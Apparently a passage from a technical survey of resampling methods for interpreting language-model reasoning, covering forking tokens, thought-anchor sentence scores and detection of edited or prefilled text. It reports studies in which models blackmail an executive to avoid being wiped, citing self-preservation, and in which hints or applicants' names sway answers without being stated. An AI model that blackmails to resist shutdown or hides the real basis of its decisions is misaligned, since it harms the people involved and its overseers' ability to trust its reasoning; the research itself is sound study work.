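This test uses only the distance from the starting probabilities, so it can miss a change of direction. If three answers are equally likely at the start, certainty in the first is as far from the starting probabilities as certainty in the second, and a jump from one to the other leaves the curve flat. The test also gave many false alarms on answers where little changed. The researchers reduced these by adjusting the test's noise settings by hand and adding a little random noise to the curves.

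### Where GPT-3.5's answers turned

One question was about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start of the answer, the most likely outcome was Robin Tunney, which was correct. It remained so until the 34th token, where the model began to name the actress and wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. When the program forced "Robin" at the same position, the outcomes were completely different. The final answer's probability of close to 100% was accurate given the rest of the text, but it didn't show that the model had earlier favoured another answer.

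In one physics question, a single digit decided the model's answer. The model had just written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but in the next sentence it began the result with "9" (54% probable) instead of "8" (29%) and answered 9.8.

Other forks came at tokens that a person reading the answer to find where it went wrong would hardly suspect. In a maths problem about electricity use, the correct answer, 21, was the most likely one at the start. Later, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by", although the parenthesis contained only a remark that the solution did not need. Bigelow and colleagues also found forks at space characters.

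The researchers applied the method to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Answers with at least one sudden change | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin shows heads | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve school maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
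| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice academic questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story towards one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Many of the changes in LastLetter came at the end, when the model wrote out the answer, as one would expect. These late changes are less interesting to an investigator than changes in the middle of the reasoning.

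The last column concerns branches that the model did not take. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, writing the likely token moves the outcome distribution so little that the test for sudden changes would probably ignore it, even though the rival leads somewhere else entirely. The researchers therefore added up, at each position, the probabilities of all alternatives whose outcome distribution was more than 0.6 away from that of the written token, by the same distance measure as before. With this sum as the hazard h(t), the standard formula for the chance of getting through the whole text without drawing such a token is:

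S = Π over t of [ 1 − h(t) ]

Small hazards add up quickly. With a hazard of 2% at each of 80 positions, the chance of survival is only 20%. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the product of the hazards from 1, which would bring survival closer to 1 as hazards accumulate. The paper's survival curves fall, as they should under the standard formula.)

By this measure, most answers had a low chance of survival, but the figures are doubtful. In CoinFlip, the outcome distributions hardly changed, and Bigelow and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was certain of its answer from the start. If so, few alternative tokens could lead to a different answer, because the starting distribution would already include their outcomes. Yet a mean survival of 0.20 implies that they were common. The double weighting of samples may explain the discrepancy, since it could make two similar branches look very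 different, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The researchers asked whether forks are simply improbable tokens, and found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a sudden change there. Many of the clearest changes fell on tokens with high probabilities. But by the arithmetic above, a token at 0.99 cannot move the outcome by more than one percentage point, so some of these changes were probably spread over a few neighbouring tokens, as in the paper's own examples, or were false alarms. Someone reading a coloured display can more safely conclude that an improbable token may well have little effect on the answer, and that a probable one can have an alternative that leads to a very different answer.

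Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may decide what to say as they write, whereas people usually plan their replies to some degree. The "Mia" case shows that the answer was still open before that token and that the token influenced it. But resampling uses only the model's outputs, so it can't show how the name led to the answer, or whether the activations already contained both candidates.

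Such a scan used about a million tokens per answer, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's price, and the whole study cost about $500. The researchers found that 10 to 20 samples per alternative gave nearly the same number of changes as 30. Even so, the method is too slow and expensive to run after every edit in an interactive session.

### Fewer samples

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the computation required. An AI agent named Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The team used two open models of 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. On 100 multiple-choice questions, they drew 200 continuations for each likely alternative, at every token for Llama and at every sentence for the reasoning model, whose answers were much longer. This sampling took 1.77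 billion tokens and provided the reference for estimates that use less computation.

The outcome distribution jumps up and down from token to token when it is estimated from few samples, but with hundreds it becomes smooth apart from a few sharp changes. As the number of samples S grew, the jumps shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, which is how sampling noise shrinks, so most of the apparent forks in a small sample are noise.

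Neighbouring positions therefore carry much the same information, so a program can pool them. *Forking Fast* first looks for sudden changes and cuts the text there. It then averages the answer counts of nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight, but never averages across a cut, because that would blur a real fork. It holds back some of the samples and chooses the settings that predict them best.

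The researchers measured error as the total variation distance between an estimate p and the reference q:

TVD = ½ Σ over k of | pₖ − qₖ |

If X has a probability of 0.73 in the reference and 0.80 in the estimate, the distance is 0.07. The table shows how many times more unsmoothed samples one would need for the same accuracy.

| Samples per alternative | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | Reasoning model, every sentence |
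|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With 30 samples at every token, smoothing gave about the same accuracy as 220 samples without it. The average error above the unavoidable noise in the reference was 0.0265 with 5 samples and 0.0056 with 100. It is less clear how much money this saves in practice. The paper claims that smoothing combined with wider spacing can "cut the total budget by 1/8", which could mean saving an eighth or spending only an eighth. Elsewhere it gives a gain of about fifteen times within stable stretches and about four times if the forks must stay equally accurate.

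Investigators care about the forks, where the method helps least. Smoothing improved the estimates near forks when the researchers counted every shift of at least 0.10. The advantage disappeared when they counted only shifts of at least 0.15, and at 0.20 the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Wide spacing did more damage. With 30 samples, the error near forks rose from 0.067 when the program sampled every fourth token to 0.159 when it sampled every sixteenth, which in effect missed the fork. The method also understated its uncertainty. On the questions used to develop it, its 90% ranges contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time. Nobody has yet tested the method on larger models or open-ended questions.

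An investigator who already suspects a particular token does not need the scan. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, ten continuations from each token would give a difference between the branches of about 0.70, with a standard error of 0.16. Multiplying both figures by the rival token's probability of 0.1, which is known exactly, gives the effect of writing the likely token as 0.07, with a standard error of 0.016. Measuring that effect by sampling before and after the likely token, without forcing the rival, would take about 290 continuations at each point, and the standard error would still be twice as large. Any branching editor that accepts a prefill can force the two tokens, provided the investigator also counts how many branches end in each answer.

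## Resampling a chain of thought sentence by sentence

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so forcing alternatives token by token takes a lot of compute, and a single token is rarely a whole step of reasoning. Researchers therefore resample from sentence boundaries instead. They let the model continue many times with a chosen sentence and many times without it, then compare the final answers.

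### Why one chain of thought is weak evidence

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought cannot show what caused a model's answer, even though it reads like an explanation. The model could have written many other chains after the same prompt, and it might have given the same answer without the reason it stated. In their tests of a model that screened job applications, chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no effect, because the text before it had already led to that answer.

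Steps that affect the answer can also look just like steps that don't. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem in which a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first statement did not change the model's chance of reaching the correct answer it eventually gave. The second led it to find a sign error in the position of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

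Du and colleagues also had other language models read chains of thought from a small Qwen model and pick out the important steps. Without special training, the best of these judges scored between a ninth and a sixth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

### From a cut to an importance score

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the sentence-level procedure on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran the model on 1,000 maths problems and chose ten difficult ones that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, so that any given attempt could plausibly succeed or fail. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, giving 20 chains with an average of 144 sentences.

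An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. This can make early sentences look worthless. If the model would reliably do the crucial calculation later, the interruption prevents it, and the forced answers are wrong whatever the early sentences were. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To measure the importance of a sentence Sᵢ, they proceed as follows:

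1. Keep the text before Sᵢ and sample 100 continuations. Each begins with a replacement sentence, Tᵢ.
2. Keep Sᵢ as well and sample 100 continuations from there.
3. From the first group, discard the continuations whose replacement says much the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

In the third step, a small embedding model turns the original sentence and its replacement into vectors, and a program computes their cosine similarity. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8. The researchers chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different. Nobody has shown that this cut-off marks a change of meaning.

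The importance of the sentence is then

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A′ stands for the final answers after a different replacement and A for those after Sᵢ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over answers a of p(a) × log( p(a) ÷ q(a) )

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. The continuations with Sᵢ are also used as the continuations without the next sentence, so a chain needs about 100 runs per sentence, or over 14,000 for a chain of average length.

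### A short trace with invented numbers

Suppose a model has to say how many posts a straight 30-metre fence needs if they stand 5 metres apart, with one at each end. The correct answer is 7, but dividing 30 by 5 gives 6. The model writes:

1. "The fence is 30 metres long and has a post every 5 metres."
2. "Let me mark where each post goes."
3. "The posts stand at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30."
4. "So the answer is 7."

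To test sentence 2, the researcher samples 100 continuations without it and 100 with it. All the numbers here are invented.

| Continuations | Number | Answer 7 | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sentence 2, similar replacement | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Without sentence 2, different replacement | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| With sentence 2 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Without the filter, the model answers 7 in 67% of the runs that lack the sentence, compared with 95% of those that have it. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.39. But 60 of the 100 replacements proposed the same plan in other words. Among the other 40, only 25% of runs end in 7, and the importance is

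0.25 × log(0.25 ÷ 0.95) + 0.75 × log(0.75 ÷ 0.05) = 1.70

Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when few of the replacements are different from the original sentence, for example fewer than ten. Sentence 3 has this problem. Once the model has proposed marking the posts, it nearly always lists their positions, so perhaps only 3 of 100 replacements are different. Suppose 96% of the runs with sentence 3 end in 7. If 2 of the 3 runs with different replacements end in 6, the importance of sentence 3 is 1.52, almost as high as that of the plan. If only 1 of the 3 ends in 6, it is 0.46.

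### Plans and doubts, or calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Calculations were the most common, at 32.7%, and had the largest effect when the researchers forced an immediate answer. With resampling, the most important types were plans and expressions of doubt, which include decisions to go back and try something else. This is probably because a plan often determines the calculation that follows. The researchers called such influential sentences thought anchors and found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same problems.

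One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19 rather than 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits but the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero. In the correct chain, the model's early reasoning pointed to 20, and its chance of ending up at 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The chance rose steeply at sentence 13, which proposed converting the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

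The incorrect chain for the same problem has no such turning point. In *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, Merck (2025) notes that the chain's closing summary gives 19 as the minimal number of digits but then switches to 20, on the grounds that one usually converts each base-16 digit to four binary digits. The model had gone back and forth between two readings of the question. Merck found this by reading the text, since the counts of final answers could not have shown it.

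The same runs also show how one sentence affects another. The researchers count how often a later sentence, or one very similar to it, appears with and without the earlier one:

importance(Sᵢ → S) = P(S appears | Sᵢ) − P(S appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability of the model writing that it would check every step.

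### How far the attention measures agreed

Bogdan and colleagues compared these scores with two measures taken inside the model. A transformer's attention consists of many heads, each of which draws on earlier text differently. Some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences long after the model has written them. The first measure is how much attention a sentence gets from these heads. For the second, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

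Both measures agreed only weakly with resampling. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation averaged 0.22 for the receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlations were positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 chains, respectively. Bogdan and colleagues describe the correlation for the receiver heads as weak to moderate but consistent. They consider the correlations for blocked attention substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods capture partly different things. The results are evidence that the measures have something in common, but the correlations are far too low for one measure to replace another. For instance, sentences that check earlier work got a lot of attention from receiver heads but had low importance under resampling.

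Disabling heads gave modest support to the idea that receiver heads matter. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems from 64.1% to 27.7% when they were receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

Later work confirms that the ranking depends on the measure. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head score to a smaller model of the same family and again found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the influential ones. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) instead masked passages and measured how far the probability of the answer dropped, and found that masking calculations caused the largest drop. This is expected because masking a calculation removes a number that the answer needs, whereas a model that continues from the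 cut can work out the number again.

### What the public interface draws

Bogdan and colleagues put their results on a public website, which draws a chain of thought as a graph. Each sentence is a node, and more important sentences have larger nodes. Dashed grey lines connect sentences that affect one another. Hovering over a node shows the sentence's properties and lets the user compare alternative continuations.

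The graph's lines come from counts of sentences in resampled text, so it is not a wiring diagram of the model's reasoning. A line between two sentences may represent an indirect influence that passed through several others. In their slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) list interpretability and offline debugging as the website's uses.

### Steps that come back after deletion

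If someone deletes a sentence from a model's chain of thought, the model may write the same thing a few lines later. The deletion then hardly changes the answer, even if the idea is essential. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they have to remove its content before the model stops writing it again.

A sentence's resilience is the number of times its idea returns after resampling. The researchers resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, they add one to the count and resample from where the idea returned. They stop when no match is similar enough, so an idea that the model drops at the first attempt has a resilience of 0.

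They then compute importance from continuations in which the idea never returns, and call the result counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

In the fence example, suppose that 12 of the 40 runs with a different second sentence later mark the posts after all, and 9 of those 12 end in 7. Only one of the other 28 ends in 7. Using just those 28 runs raises the plan's importance from 1.70 to 2.74.

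This calculation discards the 12 runs, which could exaggerate the effect. A run that has already settled on 6 is unlikely to mark the posts, so the 28 runs probably include many that were going wrong for other reasons. Macar and colleagues resample at the point where an idea returns, which should reduce this bias because it changes the run instead of dropping it.

### Do stated reasons cause decisions?

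The researchers used this measure to study a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm, and reads that the firm's technology chief plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which readers may naturally take as the motive.

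Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four open models (two Qwen models, a Nemotron version of Llama, and DeepSeek-R1). They sampled 100 continuations per sentence, and another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Plans, such as a proposal to email the technology chief about the affair, scored higher. The simpler measure, which does not account for ideas that reappear, showed little difference between sentence types.

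Macar and colleagues suggest that the model writes such sentences to rationalise the blackmail, and that the sentences do not cause it. The results support the claim that the sentences are not the cause, but are weaker evidence about the motive. After the deletion, the prompt still contains the announcement of the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. A sentence that repeats this may add nothing, although the threat itself could still drive the decision. Testing that would require changing the prompt. The researchers call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether current models act to preserve themselves.

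The job applications raised the opposite problem, an influence that the chain of thought hardly ever mentions. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers changed the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied. They collected 500 chains for each résumé and name, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. On one résumé, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the interview rate by 5.9 percentage points. On another, sentences recalling that the question was only whether to interview him raised it by 7.5 points.

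Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men, though the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions on average, and this was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The names seem to have affected the decision largely by changing which ordinary reasons the model wrote. Because the regression did not use resampling, it is weaker evidence of cause.

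A third test used multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, Macar and colleagues picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the chain's first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and ran it 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small choices along the way.

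Part of that rise would occur without any hint, because a chain that ends in B will contain text that leads to B. Chains that reached B by chance would make a good comparison. The researchers have better evidence that the hint affected the reasoning itself. Across all their chains, the word "Wait", which the model often uses when it begins to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

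Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They asked a small Qwen model to judge 100 everyday moral conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its chains contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer, compared with 15% with a hint. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a hint in the prompt can fix the answer before the reasoning starts, leaving nothing for the written steps to change. Once the hint is removed, any remaining bias has to come from the written reasoning.

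### Objections to the score

Du and colleagues object to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it has no direction. A sentence that leads the model to the right answer can get the same score as one that leads it away, and shifts among irrelevant wrong answers also count. They propose a signed measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage:

advantage = P(answer | text with the step) − P(answer | text before the step)

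In the fence example, the advantage of sentence 2 for the answer 7 is 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28. This measure needs no similarity filter, so it avoids the unstable scores that come from having only a few different replacements. But, as with single tokens, a step that the model would almost certainly have written anyway gets a low score, so an indispensable intermediate result in a long logical calculation can have an advantage of zero.

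Du and colleagues applied this measure to small Qwen models and partly confirmed the earlier ranking. Expressions of doubt were again among the steps most likely to matter in correct solutions. Calculations were also among them when the smallest model ran in thinking mode, in which it reasons at greater length. Important steps were rare. With thinking mode off, about 2% of that model's steps changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, and the share was even lower with it on. Anyone who tests a few sentences by hand will therefore mostly pick ones that make little difference.

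Another objection is that a token limit can make the success rate jump even when no sentence has contributed an insight. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a continuation from a late cut has less work left to do, so if every continuation gets the same number of tokens, more of the late ones finish. As a control, Bulut also had the model start afresh with as many tokens as the existing text and the continuation combined. Across 89 maths problems and two small models (178 combinations), only one apparent breakthrough met the criteria for showing that the earlier text had real value.

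This affects curves over a whole chain more than the score of a single sentence, since neighbouring cuts leave almost the same amount of work. But it is still a real issue for Thought Anchors. On one of the paper's problems, Merck found that many continuations reached the token limit without giving an answer.

### Cheaper estimates

Merck reduced the sampling about a hundredfold for a narrower task, finding the main error in an incorrect solution. The method assumes that the chance of success drops once, at some unknown sentence, and it starts each new run where the result should best narrow down the location of the drop. On the ten incorrect chains from Thought Anchors, 100 runs per chain were usually enough to find a plausible location. The method cannot report that there was no single error, which is how it failed on the base-16 problem.

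*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which scores sentences without generating new text. It removes one sentence, leaves the rest unchanged, and computes the log-probability of every later sentence in a single pass. A 144-sentence chain takes roughly 150 passes, depending on the length of the prompt, and the method requires an interface that returns log-probabilities for existing text. When the researchers checked the scores by perturbing the text, AttriCoT did better than the blocked-attention method from Thought Anchors, by up to 15% to 30% on school maths problems.

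Unlike resampling, AttriCoT measures how well the existing text still fits without the sentence. If someone deletes the plan from the fence example but leaves the list of positions, "So the answer is 7" should remain very likely, since the list still has seven entries. AttriCoT would therefore show little direct influence of the plan on the answer, while resampling shows a large influence because the model often never writes the list without the plan.

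### What never appears in the text

A resampling score supports the claim that, in this context, writing this sentence instead of the model's own alternatives changed the later text by a certain amount. Handwritten alternatives can give other results, as Macar and colleagues also found. The score does not explain how the model produced that change.

That gap may be smaller on hard problems. Macar and colleagues argue that when a task needs more computation than a single pass through the model allows, the model has to write down intermediate goals and results, so much of the reasoning is in the text. But some of it can still be hidden. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) translated a small Llama model's activations into tokens while it reasoned about questions with a hint. Tokens related to the hint often appeared in these translations at the start of numbered steps and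 near words such as "however", and resampling the text alone would not reveal them.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it. Classifiers trained on the model's activations distinguished important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, even before the model had written the steps that followed. A strong language model reading only the text reached at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had used the model's own gradients to help derive the labels, which could favour the activations, so they repeated the test with other labels. The result shows that the activations contain information about a step's importance, but not that the model uses it.

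Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two levels in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They keep one response fixed and measure how changing the prompt alters the model's next-token probabilities throughout that response, which avoids sampling noise. They then train a small module to edit the residual stream so that the original prompt produces the altered probabilities. They trace which of these edits matter to look for where in the model the prompt change takes effect.

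## Editing the model's words by hand

Resampling leaves the wording to the model, but in an interactive editor, a researcher is more likely to type a new sentence into the model's answer or reasoning and let the model continue. This takes seconds and tests exactly the idea the researcher has in mind. However, the model would not have written that sentence itself, so if the outcome changes, the cause may be the new idea or the unfamiliar wording. The outcome may also stay the same only because the model ignored a sentence that did not fit.

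Researchers call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. A sentence the model wrote in one context can be off-policy in another.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences meant to deter the model, which suggested an alternative or a pause, or raised a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern or a question about the plan. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from the reasoning of other models or of the same model in other runs. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write candidates at the insertion point and kept those that an embedding model placed close to the intended meaning.

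Off-policy sentences from all three sources had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, and the direction of the effect was inconsistent. Resampled sentences had larger effects that mostly went the intended way, and they sometimes eliminated the behaviour. Results were similar at the most important positions in each chain of thought and at random ones. Macar and colleagues argue that off-policy edits have small, unstable effects because an out-of-place sentence puts the model in an unusual context, where it tends to ignore or correct the sentence.

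They also classified the text right after each insertion, and repeated the test on maths problems.

| Task | Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
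| Maths | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Maths | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, but changed their plans almost equally often after both. These immediate reactions therefore don't explain the large gap in final outcomes. One reason for the gap may be that models don't always change their plans in the intended direction. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model dropped an idea about the technology chief's passcode and considered telling others about his affair instead.

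The published examples also show that a single continuation can establish little. The same resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", appears twice after the same text. The model carried on as before in one case and changed its plan in the other.

In maths, the models ignored a third of the resampled sentences but fewer than a tenth of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on context than a remark about strategy does. Handwritten edits were weak in two decision scenarios, but researchers should not assume they are weak in other tasks.

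Wording alone also seems unlikely to explain the gap. "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one of the handwritten sentences, would fit almost anywhere, while "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it. Resampling can also supply a doubt only where the model sometimes expresses one, which may be where its decision is still open. Sentences that the same model had written in other runs worked no better than handwritten ones, so an unfamiliar style cannot be the main problem. An AI agent with access to log-probabilities wrote more probable insertions, but these were still less effective than resampled ones. The effect seems to depend on whether the sentence follows from the particular line of thought it interrupts.

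### Asking whether a message is foreign

If models can tell that someone has edited their text, they might react to the editing itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in several ways in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. The largest test covered 14 models and used 198 conversations from two public datasets. The researchers made 14 versions of each conversation, 2,772 items in all. Some versions kept every original message, while the others replaced one of the assistant's messages with text from another source, usually another language model. The tested model then rated from 0 to 100 how likely this message was to have come from a different source than the assistant's other messages.

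The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the GLTR experiments, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.80, meaning it gave the replaced message the higher rating in about 80% of random pairs of one replaced and one original message. A model with this score could detect about 46% of the replaced messages while wrongly flagging 10% of the originals, if both sets of ratings followed bell curves of equal width. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.51. Three older GPT models scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they tended to rate the original messages as more suspicious.

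None of the original messages came from the tested model, so the test measures whether a model can spot a change of author in someone else's conversation, not whether it can recognise its own words. In one conversation, the assistant chatted casually about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, but one of its messages had been replaced with a long, formal list of resources written by GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 gave this message an 85 because of the abrupt change of style, while GPT-4o-mini gave it a 10.

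The models were worse at identifying which sentences were foreign. Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of named sentences that were foreign with the share of foreign sentences that the model named. The score was low partly because the whole message was foreign in most items, so a model that named only the most telling sentence got little credit. For example, naming only one of 13 foreign sentences gives a score of 0.14.

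### Detecting an edit and resisting it

Another test by Wang and colleagues is closer to what happens in an editor. They asked eight models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option at the start of the model's reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. If the model's final choice went against the inserted text, they counted it as resistance. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, and counted it as detection if the model correctly said that the inserted text wasn't its own.

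Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that it had written. When the foreign text opened the answer, Opus 4.5 detected it but still followed it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual choice without detecting the insertion in 12%. When the foreign text was an earlier reply, these figures were 4% and 28%.

To separate wording from content, the researchers had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. For Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 10% to 34%, but had practically no effect on resistance. When the inserted text opposed the model's usual choice instead of supporting it, the odds of resistance were about 32 times as high, while the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high. Content was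 bound to have some effect on resistance, since a model that keeps its usual choice resists only text that opposes it. Still, the comparison suggests that a model that drifts back to its original answer after an edit is mostly reacting to the edit's content.

The effect of wording was even stronger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and absent for Gemini 3 Flash. The text before rephrasing was not quite on-policy either, because the tested model wrote it after the researchers told it to argue for a given option.

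The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. With foreign text in the reasoning, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of foreign text it caught and the share of its own text it recognized as its own) was 72% when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first. A warning before the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. But it also made Opus 4.5 doubt earlier replies that nobody had edited, and the rate of these false alarms rose from 1% to 12% in the measure of resistance.

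Many of the cues had little to do with authorship. When Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected foreign reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, chiefly a visible tag around the reasoning, which it rarely writes for casual questions. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its verdict, but a test with longer transcripts gave direct evidence that formatting mattered. The testing software had left hidden tags in messages by GPT-5.2, and removing them changed how often Opus 4.5 disowned those messages. An editor that drops a space or leaves a stray tag at the edit can have the same effect.

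### Altered reasoning

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited models' written reasoning instead of their answers. They tested four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model) on science, maths and general knowledge questions. They changed half of the chains of thought and told the model that a change was possible. Without that warning, the models did no better than guessing at detecting changes.

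With it, they did only slightly better, often not significantly so, even though some changes were drastic. In most of the science and general knowledge results, models could not reliably tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing. It was about as hard for them to detect that the whole chain had been replaced with another model's. They did best when the researchers had inserted a step unrelated to the problem.

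In a separate test on general knowledge questions, the researchers told the models the type of change and asked them to locate it. The models found the irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but found a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10%.

The models did not detect changes to their own reasoning significantly better than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models recognise abnormal reasoning in general and have no special ability to recognise changes to their own. That is plausible, but with 200 questions per condition, the test would probably miss an advantage of less than ten percentage points.

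These results look weaker than those for Opus 4.5, and several differences between the experiments could explain this. Napa and colleagues mostly kept the direction of the argument, while Wang and colleagues inserted opinions the model did not usually express. The choice of models probably matters too. On the preference questions, the open models in Wang and colleagues' test, including earlier DeepSeek and Qwen models, detected almost nothing. Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to do better but could not test them, because those models' interfaces do not accept prefilled reasoning.

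### Watching the model continue

Wang and colleagues also had the 14 models continue the edited conversations with no hint that anyone had changed them. Each model wrote 2,772 continuations and mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of them. In the conversation about crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did not comment on the formal list, although it had rated the list as suspicious when asked. It continued in the list's formal style, so the foreign wording influenced the model without any remark that would have alerted a researcher.

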